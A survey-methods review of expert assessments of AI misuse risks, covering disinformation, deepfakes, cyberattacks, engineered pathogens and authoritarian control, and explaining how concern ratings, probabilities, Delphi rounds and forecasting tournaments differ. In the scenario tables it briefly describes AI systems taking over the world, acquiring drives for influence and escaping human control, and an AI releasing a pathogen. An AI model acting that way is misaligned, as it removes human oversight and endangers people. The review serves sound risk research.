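# Expert assessments of catastrophic and societal misuse risks from AI

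## What these surveys ask and how to read the answers

Surveys of experts are one of the main sources of evidence on the misuse of artificial intelligence, because the worst outcomes people fear have not happened, so there are no cases to count. Since 2016, research groups have asked AI researchers, biosecurity specialists, skilled forecasters and security officials how likely such misuse is and how much harm it could do. The surveys cover disinformation, the manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, engineered disease and authoritarian control.

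The answers are hard to compare because some are ratings of concern and others are probabilities. In 2023, 86% of the AI researchers who answered the survey for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) thought the spread of false information with AI deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), biosecurity and biology experts gave a median chance of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

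The 86% is a share of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, while the 0.3% is the chance of an event, so comparing them doesn't show that experts consider false information by far the greater danger. The researchers also considered a scenario over thirty years, with no minimum amount of harm, whereas the epidemic forecasters considered a specified death toll in a single year, 2028. One person could consistently call epidemics an extreme concern and put their yearly chance at 0.3%.

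### What counts as misuse

Misuse means harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system. A criminal who clones a voice to obtain a bank transfer misuses AI, and so does a ministry that uses face recognition to find dissidents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), uses a slightly narrower definition, under which misuse must also go against the developer's intent. This would exclude a government that builds its own surveillance system, so the wider definition suits a subject that includes authoritarian control.

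An accident is harm that nobody intended. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues goals its developer did not intend. Structural harm arises from competition and incentives among many actors, so changing any one person's behaviour would have barely changed the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued for this last category in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because analysts then tended to sort all risks into misuse or accident.

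A real case can fit more than one category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although the crash at first looked like a failure of machine vision. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The death was an accident with a structural cause, and involved no misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly groups risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and treats the groups as overlapping.

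Survey questions also combine misuse with accidents. The 86% figure comes from a question about AI making it easy to spread false information, which covers both propaganda campaigns and honest users who pass on a chatbot's error. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database of risks gathered from published frameworks, lists inadvertent falsehoods under misinformation and deliberate campaigns under malicious use. Epidemic forecasts have a related problem. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked about human-caused outbreaks, which they defined to include laboratory leaks as well as attacks. The resulting probability is at best an upper limit on the probability of an outbreak caused by misuse.

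### Five kinds of answer

A concern rating is a verbal grade, and Grace and colleagues offered four, from "no concern" to "extreme concern". The format is quick, so a survey can cover many scenarios. But a respondent may choose "extreme" because a harm looks likely, because it would be disastrous, or for both reasons, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate these. Respondents can also rate every scenario as extreme.

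A forced ranking prevents experts from naming every risk as a top concern. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to choose the three risks out of 24 that most concerned them. If every expert chooses three, the shares add up to 300% and the average share is 12.5%. A risk chosen by a quarter of the panel therefore has twice the average share, though the other three quarters may still be very worried about it. This ranking can differ a good deal from a ranking by severity. For example, overreliance on AI came eighth among these experts' top concerns and twentieth by severity.

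With an open-ended question, respondents name their own worry and the researchers sort the replies into groups. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which 9% of researchers named misinformation as their greatest worry. When respondents to what appears to be the same survey were given a list, 77% chose misinformation and fake news as a concern, according to Tech Brew (2025). The two figures are compatible because people can have many concerns and volunteer only one. The results also depend on how the replies are sorted. The open replies were 11% "malicious use" and 10% "misuse", which the definition above would combine into about a fifth of the sample.

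A probability forecast is a stated percentage chance that a defined event happens by a given date. Anyone can check it once the date has passed, but for rare events a single check reveals very little. If 2028 passes without a large epidemic, that will be almost no evidence on whether a forecast of 0.03% was better than one of 3%. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and rejects the published extinction estimates as a basis for policy. It lists only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic: induction from past cases, deduction from theory, and subjective judgement. Epidemic forecasts seem somewhat easier to justify, since past outbreaks and attacks provide at least some cases to reason from.

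Finally, a conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that something else is true. The experts in the epidemic study raised their median from 0.3% to 1.5% a year on the assumption that AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The 1.5% carries no prediction that AI will pass the test, but arithmetic ties the two numbers together:

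P(epidemic) = P(pass) × P(epidemic if pass) + P(fail) × P(epidemic if fail)

A forecaster who answered 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test must have thought a pass was at most 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. On learning that AI had passed, that forecaster should raise the overall estimate to 1.5%. Group medians may not fit this formula exactly, because each median may come from a different person. AI may not cause the whole increase either, because a world in which AI passes the test may differ from the present one in other ways.

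### Likelihood, severity and expected harm

Suppose a panel compares two harms, with invented numbers:

| Harm | Chance in a year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack that shuts down hospitals | 80% | 50 | 40 |
| Engineered epidemic | 0.2% | 500,000 | 1,000 |

Panellists put the cyberattack first if they rank by likelihood and the epidemic first if they rank by severity. Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity, which gives 1,000 deaths for the epidemic and 40 for the cyberattack. If the chance of the epidemic were only 0.005%, its expected toll would fall to 25 deaths and the cyberattack would rank first, even though the epidemic would be just as severe. The two expected tolls are equal when the chance of the epidemic is 0.008%. Two experts who agree on everything else could therefore rank the harms in opposite orders because their estimates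 of one tiny probability differ, and waiting a few years would not show who was right.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* contains a real calculation of this type. If AI systems helped many more science graduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza and to plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this increase to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase in probability implies that one such epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people.

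Surveys rarely collect all the information needed to estimate expected harm. Saeri and colleagues came fairly close by asking experts to spread 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, which captured likelihood and severity together. However, the published severity scores average those levels as numbers from 1 to 5. The step from "substantial" to "severe" therefore counts the same as the step from "severe" to "catastrophic", even though "substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties and "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths. As a result, the scores give rare disasters much less weight than an estimate of expected deaths would.

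### Mean and median

Answers about rare events tend to bunch near zero, with a few far above the rest. Suppose ten experts give these yearly chances of some catastrophe: 0.01%, 0.02%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 20%. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 0.3%. The mean, the sum divided by ten, is about 2.5%, and about four-fifths of it comes from one person. If that person had said 60%, the mean would rise to about 6.5% and the median would stay at 0.3%.

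Among the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed, the median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold difference. The median therefore doesn't show that the panel agreed on 0.3%. Grace and colleagues found a milder gap, between a median of 5% and a mean of 9%, when they asked about extremely bad long-run outcomes from advanced AI.

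Whether a median or a mean is the better summary depends on the purpose. A median limits the effect of one careless or eccentric reply. But if an alarmed minority might be right, its estimates arguably belong in a calculation of expected harm, and a mean gives them weight. Williams and colleagues report medians for epidemics, while Saeri and colleagues report means for catastrophic outcomes, so their percentages could differ even if the two panels held identical views.

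### Who answers

AI researchers know what current systems can do and how quickly the methods improve, but few have grown a virus or run an influence campaign. Grace and colleagues also describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Domain experts, such as virologists and security analysts, know which steps of an attack are difficult and can judge whether AI helps with them. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk for a similar reason, because generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 risks apart.

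Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. They are likely to start from how often similar events have happened and to avoid overconfidence. Parry and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted the results of one laboratory trial more accurately than virologists or biosecurity experts did, but warn against drawing a firm conclusion from a single noisy comparison. Skill on ordinary political questions may also not carry over to events with a one-in-a-thousand chance. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who has led forecasting studies of existential risk, conceded that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

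Security officials may see intelligence and incident reports that never become public. This helps them judge what attackers already do, but it is less clear that it helps them predict what future AI will allow. Outsiders usually cannot check the evidence behind officials' answers, and officials have budgets and policies to defend.

### How a Delphi study works

Most surveys collect each person's view once. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several anonymous rounds and see the group's ratings and reasons between rounds. In the three-round Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues (2025), experts gave ratings in September and could explain them in writing. In October, they received charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymized written reasons, and could revise their answers. The researchers repeated this step in November. They pre-filled each expert's earlier answers to save effort, which may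 also have made it easier to leave them unchanged. Of 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

In a Delphi study, anonymity makes it harder for a famous or confident panelist to sway the group. Exchanging reasons also clears up some misunderstandings, such as different readings of a definition, so any remaining disagreement should be closer to a genuine difference of opinion. But a panel can still converge on a wrong answer, and panelists who see the group's average may move towards it without learning anything. Agreement at the end of the study is therefore evidence of what the panel thinks after discussion, but only indirect evidence about the risk.

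### Self-selection and question wording

People who worry about a risk may be more likely to answer a survey about it. If 300 of 1,000 researchers are worried, and 24% of the worried reply but only 11% of the rest do, the survey gets 72 worried replies and 77 others. The overall response rate is an unremarkable 15%, but the worried share appears to be 48% instead of 30%.

Grace and colleagues had a response rate of 15% in 2023. They paid participants, revealed little about the subject in advance, and found no bias large enough to change the results much. Only about a tenth of respondents had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, which suggests that the sample was not full of committed activists. Selection bias towards concerned people seems a greater risk for Saeri and colleagues, who recruited partly through a public self-nomination form and had experts rate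 severity only in fields where they claimed expertise. They acknowledge that both choices may have favoured people with heightened concern.

Wording can shift answers as much as the choice of respondents. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how many years would pass before machines had a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and the typical answer was 17. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their answers implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues also cite a more extreme case from Karger's work, in which college graduates who first saw example odds of unlikely events gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly six orders of magnitude lower than others did. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object to how Grace and colleagues framed their questions, and to the survey's funding links with effective altruism, a movement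 that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity's existence. Because Grace and colleagues assigned different wordings to respondents at random, readers can at least see how large some of the framing effects are. When a survey gives everyone the same wording, the effect may be just as large, but readers can't measure it.

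## 2016 to 2022: the first rankings and the first probabilities

The research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016 but did not ask them about misuse. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* contains the full questionnaire, which is mostly about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they will manage 32 particular tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. One task was to read a passage aloud so well that an expert listener could not tell the recording from a voice actor's. Criminals can use similar technology to clone a voice, but AI Impacts asked only when the task would become feasible.

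Two questions touched on catastrophe. In one, researchers divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The question did not specify a cause, so the 5% could include both misuse, such as a dictator using AI to rule forever, and a system escaping control. The other question was about misalignment. Researchers read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a capable system with a slightly wrong objective will pursue it at the expense of things people value, and two thirds called this at least a moderately important problem.

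Respondents also had a chance to raise misuse themselves when AI Impacts asked what people most misunderstand about the risks of AI. Of the 74 who answered, two said that people underestimate systemic social risks, and none of AI Impacts' categories for the replies concerned criminals or hostile states. This is only weak evidence that researchers thought misuse unimportant, because the question invited complaints about exaggerated fears. AI Impacts did ask researchers about misuse scenarios in 2023.

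### The 2018 report on malicious use

People who work on security took up the subject sooner. In February 2017, Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired a two-day workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". The 36 listed participants included specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. On the first day they heard background talks, then discussed scenarios and possible defences in small groups. Some stayed for a second day and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and feasible.

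Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, combined notes from these discussions with their own research, and sent a draft to the participants and to other specialists for comment. The result is a collective expert judgement, but it isn't a survey. It contains no probabilities, no ranking of threats and no count of who agreed with what, and the 26 authors acknowledge many disagreements among themselves. Its lasting contribution was a way of sorting the threats into three domains:

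| Domain | Existing threats that AI could expand | New threats |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Labour-intensive cyberattacks, such as spear phishing | Impersonation by synthetic speech, automated hacking, attacks on the weaknesses of AI systems |
| Physical | Attacks with drones and autonomous weapons | Forcing driverless vehicles to crash, swarms of thousands of tiny drones |
| Political | Mass surveillance, targeted propaganda, manipulated video | Manipulation based on AI analysis of people's moods and beliefs |

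The main argument in all three domains is that AI could reduce the human labor an attack requires. In spear phishing, for example, a criminal writes a deceptive message for one particular victim. Researching the victim makes the message more convincing but takes hours, so most criminals send a crude message to many people instead. If AI does the research and the writing, they can send convincing messages to all of those people. Brundage and colleagues therefore expected more attackers, more frequent attacks and more targets. They also expected attacks to become more precise and harder to trace.

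Brundage and colleagues came closest to comparing dangers when they discussed defence. They thought that governments and large companies have the most to lose and can afford protection, so the largest harms, such as an attack on a facility that holds weapons of mass destruction, would also be the least likely. Individuals, small firms and poor states would remain exposed. They also thought that securing people against manipulation would be much harder than securing computers against hacking.

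The report covered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, that is, by about 2023. It left out indirect and structural harms, such as mass unemployment or a race between companies that neglect safety. That exclusion also ruled out the concentration of power in the few organisations that control AI services, which some participants considered the biggest threat. The report has no separate category for engineered disease, and only one listed participant came from an organisation devoted to biological risk. Concentration of power and engineered disease both became much more prominent in expert assessments after 2022.

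### Twenty crimes ranked in London

Researchers at University College London (UCL) had a panel rank the threats from AI-enabled crime, looking up to 15 years ahead. The panel met for a two-day workshop in February 2019 and had 31 members: 14 academics, 7 people from companies and 10 from government, defence and the police. Most worked in Britain. The organisers had collected examples of AI-enabled crime from research, the news and fiction, and participants could add their own. *AI-enabled future crime* (2020) describes the exercise.

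Small mixed groups judged each crime on four criteria. Harm meant damage to victims or society if the crime succeeded. Profit meant whatever the criminal wanted, including terror for a terrorist. Achievability meant how feasible the crime would be, given the technology and data it needed. Defeatability, despite its name, was scored higher for crimes that would be harder to prevent or detect.

For each criterion, a group arranged the crimes on a grid of seven columns, from least to most worrying. The columns had room for 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 crimes, so the group had to pick out the extremes and could leave the middle roughly sorted. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the scores across groups, and rescaled them so that each criterion had the same mean and spread. They then calculated a single score for each crime:

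concern = min(achievability + defeatability, harm + profit)

The first sum represents the chance that the crime succeeds and the second the damage it does. Because the formula takes the lower of the two, a crime ranks high only if it scores high on both. Suppose, with invented scores, that a fraud gets 1.8 for success and 1.1 for damage, while a terrible but difficult attack gets −1.2 and 3.5. The fraud then scores 1.1 overall and the attack −1.2, but the attack could still have the higher expected harm if it would kill enough people to outweigh its low probability. The grid could also rank crimes differently from their expected harm, because the most harmful crime got 3 points and the next two got 2, whether it would do twice as much harm as they would or a thousand times as much.

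The final ranking had three broad levels:

| Concern | Crimes |
|---|---|
| High | Impersonation by fake audio or video; driverless vehicles as weapons; tailored phishing; disruption of AI-controlled systems; large-scale blackmail; AI-written fake news |
| Medium | Military robots; sale of fraudulent "AI" services; data poisoning; learning-based cyberattacks; attack drones; locking people out of online services; tricking face recognition; manipulating markets |
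| Low | Exploiting biased algorithms; burglar robots; evading AI detection; fake reviews; AI-assisted stalking; forged art and music |

The paper's abstract gives a total of 18 crimes, but its text describes 20, the same number as in UCL's announcement, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020).

Impersonation came first because it scored high on all four criteria. Participants imagined criminals who pose as someone's child on a video call to get money from elderly parents, who talk their way into secure systems by phone, or who fake a video of a politician behaving disgracefully. People tend to believe what they see and hear, and although software could detect some fakes, participants doubted that this would last. Fake recordings can also spread by too many routes for anyone to control. The only effective defence might be for people to stop trusting recordings, but that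 would itself be harmful because anyone could then dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Profit was the lowest of the four scores, because individuals would be easier to deceive than institutions and the gains from deceiving a whole society were uncertain.

Forgery came last because it seemed unlikely to succeed and not very harmful. AI could imitate a painter's style in a digital image, but it could not make a physical painting that would fool an auction house. The participants recognised that AI-assisted stalking could be devastating, but they ranked it low because it affects one person at a time, and they were most worried about crimes that a criminal could repeat on a large scale.

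The ranking is useful mainly as a record of what a well-informed British group feared in early 2019. The workshop's organisers thought current events had influenced the discussion, particularly anxiety about election interference and disinformation. During the workshop, news broke that developers had built a text generator they considered too dangerous to release, which seemed to confirm that AI-written fake news was achievable. Participants ranked learning-based cyberattacks in the middle because they were unsure the attacks would work. The 20 crimes didn't include a biological attack, so the ranking doesn't show how the group would have compared one with a deepfake.

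### Five routes to an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or in some other way. Most writing on how AI might cause one had concerned systems that take control from humans. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wanted to know how much weight specialists gave to other causes. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers, mostly at organisations that work on AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied.

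They asked for conditional forecasts. Respondents were to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and then say how likely each of these scenarios was to have been the cause:

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single hostile system quickly becomes able to take over the world |
| Influence-seeking AI | Many systems acquire a drive for influence by accident during training, and humans lose control once the systems are capable enough |
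| Wrong targets | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over its future |
| War | Humans fight a catastrophic war that would not have happened without developments in AI |
| Misuse | One or more actors cause the catastrophe by intentional misuse of AI, outside such a war |

The medians for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Misuse therefore looked about as likely a cause as the superintelligence scenario, which had been studied far more. The war scenario partly overlaps with misuse in the wider sense, since a state that attacks with AI-designed weapons is misusing AI. A state that launches ordinary nuclear missiles because AI has upset the military balance arguably is not.

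Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar across scenarios. For the superintelligence scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and for every scenario at least one person gave 70% or more. Nearly two thirds of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. On average, answers differed from the mean by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. If the respondents had split into six equal groups, each completely certain of a different answer, the average difference would have been about 28 points. Most respondents were also unsure of their own answers. The median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one would be about the odds for a fair die).

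These percentages assume that AI causes an existential catastrophe, so the overall chance of one through misuse also depends on how likely that is. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post based on unpublished results, puts the respondents' median estimate of that likelihood at about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. Multiplying the two medians gives a very rough figure of 1% for an existential catastrophe through misuse.

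Astral Codex Ten called it surprising that misuse and war did not rank above the other scenarios, since people could do terrible things with AI long before anyone builds a superintelligence. One possible explanation is that only outcomes that permanently ruined humanity's prospects counted, and many attacks could kill millions of people without doing that. Respondents' jobs also seem to have mattered a little. People who worked on policy put war and misuse at about 15%, compared with about 10% for technical researchers.

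The definition of the catastrophe also caused some confusion. It covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Read literally, the definition includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe and powerful AI would have prevented if someone had built it in time. Clarke and colleagues meant to include such cases but did not make that clear, and one respondent recalled being unsure about them. The researchers also acknowledged problems in keeping the scenarios separate and advised readers to treat the results with caution. The sample was limited too, because everyone in it had already chosen to work on the dangers of AI.

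Martin later used this survey as the starting point for a study of misuse, *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*. Transformative AI here means AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. Martin dates the survey to 2019 but links to the survey of August 2020, so there was no separate 2019 panel. Martin also read the unpublished descriptions of "other scenarios", which included failures of automated infrastructure and the slow erosion of values and institutions.

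Martin used this material to build categories that include war, stable totalitarianism and "decay", a gradual weakening that leaves society vulnerable to other shocks. War ranked as the biggest threat, with high severity and moderate plausibility. Totalitarianism seemed less plausible, and decay was plausible but less likely to end in an existential catastrophe. Among weapons, Martin singled out bioweapons and cyberattacks for the near term, because AI could help with them through software alone and could make them accessible to more people.

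Martin's conclusions rest on scores from 1 to 10 for likelihood and for the chance of existential catastrophe. As Martin explains, these scores came from initial intuition and judgement, not from the survey. The misuse category is also very broad. It covers any catastrophe that results mainly from human decisions, including unrest after AI has replaced workers, even if nobody intended it. The survey supports the more limited point that the median respondent gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios of AI taking over or drifting from human goals. If each person's answers added up to 100%, that left the other half for war, misuse and everything else.

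### The 2022 tournament

Clarke and colleagues collected each person's opinion once. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether people who disagreed about such risks could persuade one another. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts from June to October. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes these as groups with different claims to knowledge about the future. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that discussion and prize money would lead the participants to a consensus.

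The tournament had four stages. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants first made individual forecasts. They later joined teams, debated, and wrote up the best case for the team's median and the arguments for higher and lower numbers. By the final stage, they had seen other people's forecasts and reasons and could revise their answers.

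According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, superforecasters finished with a median estimate of 0.38% for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3%, about eight times higher. Neither estimate separates misuse from misalignment or accidents.

The biological questions were closer to misuse, though they were not about AI. In a post on these results, Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute explain that the organisers kept the questions on catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the debates because detailed written arguments might have given somebody dangerous ideas. Participants answered them privately in surveys before and after the tournament. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that engineered or natural pathogens would cause extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100 was 0.012%. The biological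 risk experts' median was 1.01%, about 84 times as high.

That second figure comes from only seven people. Fourteen experts in biological risk started the tournament, eight of them graduate students, and half did not complete the final survey. The organisers recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk, so Williams warns against treating these experts as typical of the field. Even so, every group in the tournament considered pathogens less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

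Participants debated how likely a biological attack was. Most started from the rate of past attacks, which was zero for nearly every kind of attack in the questions. The exception was an attack by a state that killed at least 1,000 people, because Japan had used biological weapons against China in the Second World War. Sceptics argued that such weapons are costly, hard to aim and worse than the alternatives, so neither states nor terrorists have much reason to use them. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want them as a deterrent, and that a group bent on killing everyone would not care about aim. Most teams expected technology to make dangerous pathogens easier to produce, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to make one both lethal and contagious enough.

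Superforecasters and experts gave fairly similar answers on laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons, but their overall estimates differed sharply. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their answers to the different questions. Alternatively, the experts may have had in mind a route to disaster that the organisers didn't ask about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself. If so, part of the expert estimate for biology reflected worry about misaligned AI.

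### Why debate did not close the gap

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's forecasts. This is puzzling if forecasters weigh evidence as probability theory recommends, because sharing evidence should then bring them closer together, particularly when they can win money by being persuasive.

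Their explanation is that people have limited time and attention and look for evidence that supports what they already believe. People do this more when no outcome will embarrass them, and nobody in the tournament expected to have to answer for their forecasts in 2100. Two findings fit this explanation. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, where events could soon prove them wrong. They also overestimated how worried other people were about AI in the long run.

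An unbiased person would also give unremarkable near-term forecasts and alarming long-term ones if they thought the danger would come only from systems far more capable than those of 2022. The misjudgement of other people's views is harder to explain this way, but someone can be wrong about what others think and still be right about AI.

How the experts came to take part probably contributed to the gap too. People who consider AI very dangerous are more likely to make it their career, and the Institute advertised to organisations that study existential risk. The gap may therefore have existed before the debate began. Different ways of reasoning could then have preserved it. A forecaster who starts from past events finds no case of AI causing human extinction and needs strong reasons to give a probability far from zero. A specialist who starts from an argument about what future systems could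 do may regard the lack of past cases as irrelevant, because such systems have never existed. Another month of debate would not have produced evidence to settle which starting point is better.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned participants, all of them specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two sides searched for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

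If a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% and would raise that to 20% after some event, they must consider the event at most 0.6% likely. So a consistent sceptic will almost always think it unlikely that they will agree with the concerned side by 2030, whichever question the two sides choose, though it could still happen.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

Some surprises came within three years. By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters had done so by more. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

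| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

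On climate technology, the experts made larger errors than the superforecasters. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The superforecasters had expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI.

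Across all the resolved questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians were no more accurate than extending the trend.

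The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' near-term accuracy and their beliefs about the various risks in 2100 were all close to zero. Near-term accuracy therefore doesn't help readers decide whose long-term forecasts to trust.

The AI results still give some reason to doubt the superforecasters' low figure for extinction. People who underestimate how fast AI improves may also underestimate how much it will be able to affect the world. The effect might be small for a forecast that runs to 2100, since a milestone that arrives several years early leaves most of the period unchanged. It should matter more for forecasts of misuse over the next few years, which depend heavily on what AI can do soon.

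The resolved questions about biological weapons are much less informative. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an attack does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001, so the tenfold disagreement barely affects the result. On the mathematics medal question, the superforecasters' 2.3% would score about 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% about 0.84, a difference about 1,200 times as large. A few surprises about AI can therefore outweigh many correct forecasts that no attack would occur, and two people with very different views of biological misuse can have almost the same record.

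The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. In one, participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

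## 2023 and 2024: thousands of AI researchers rate eleven scenarios

The forecasting tournament of 2022 covered extinction and attacks with pathogens but little of the everyday misuse of AI. In October 2023, AI Impacts repeated its survey of AI researchers and included a question about eleven ways AI might do harm. The timing probably mattered, since ChatGPT was less than a year old, two widely signed open letters had warned of the dangers of AI, and governments were starting to discuss regulation.

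### The respondents and the question

Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in a leading AI journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. Of the people they reached, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. For their 2022 survey, they had contacted only a random half of the authors at two of the conferences, and 738 people took part.

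The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot in which the team offered $50 to 1,003 researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone the $50. That was generous for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and it should have attracted some people with no special interest in the dangers of AI.

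To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues gave each person a random selection of the questions. About half of the 2,778 respondents (1,345 people) rated the eleven scenarios. Their answers should represent all respondents well because the selection was random, but the 85% of contacted researchers who did not respond may have thought differently.

Respondents rated the concern each scenario deserved over the next thirty years as "no concern", "a little concern", "substantial concern" or "extreme concern". They could also add a scenario of their own. Only 115 did, and a quarter of them rated their addition "no concern" or "a little concern".

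AI is changing quickly and the question covered thirty years, so a respondent who expressed extreme concern about engineered viruses may have been thinking of chatbots in 2025 or of far more capable systems in 2050. The same survey's combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047.

### The ratings

The table lists the scenarios in order of how many respondents chose "extreme concern".

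| Place by "extreme" alone | Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| 2 | AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| 3 | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% |
| 4 | AI worsens economic inequality by benefiting some people far more than others | 71% |
| 5 | AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
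| 6 | Biased AI systems make unjust situations worse, for example in hiring | over 30% |
| 7 | A powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | over 30% |
| 8 | People interact less with each other because they spend more time with AI | over 30% |
| 9 | Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
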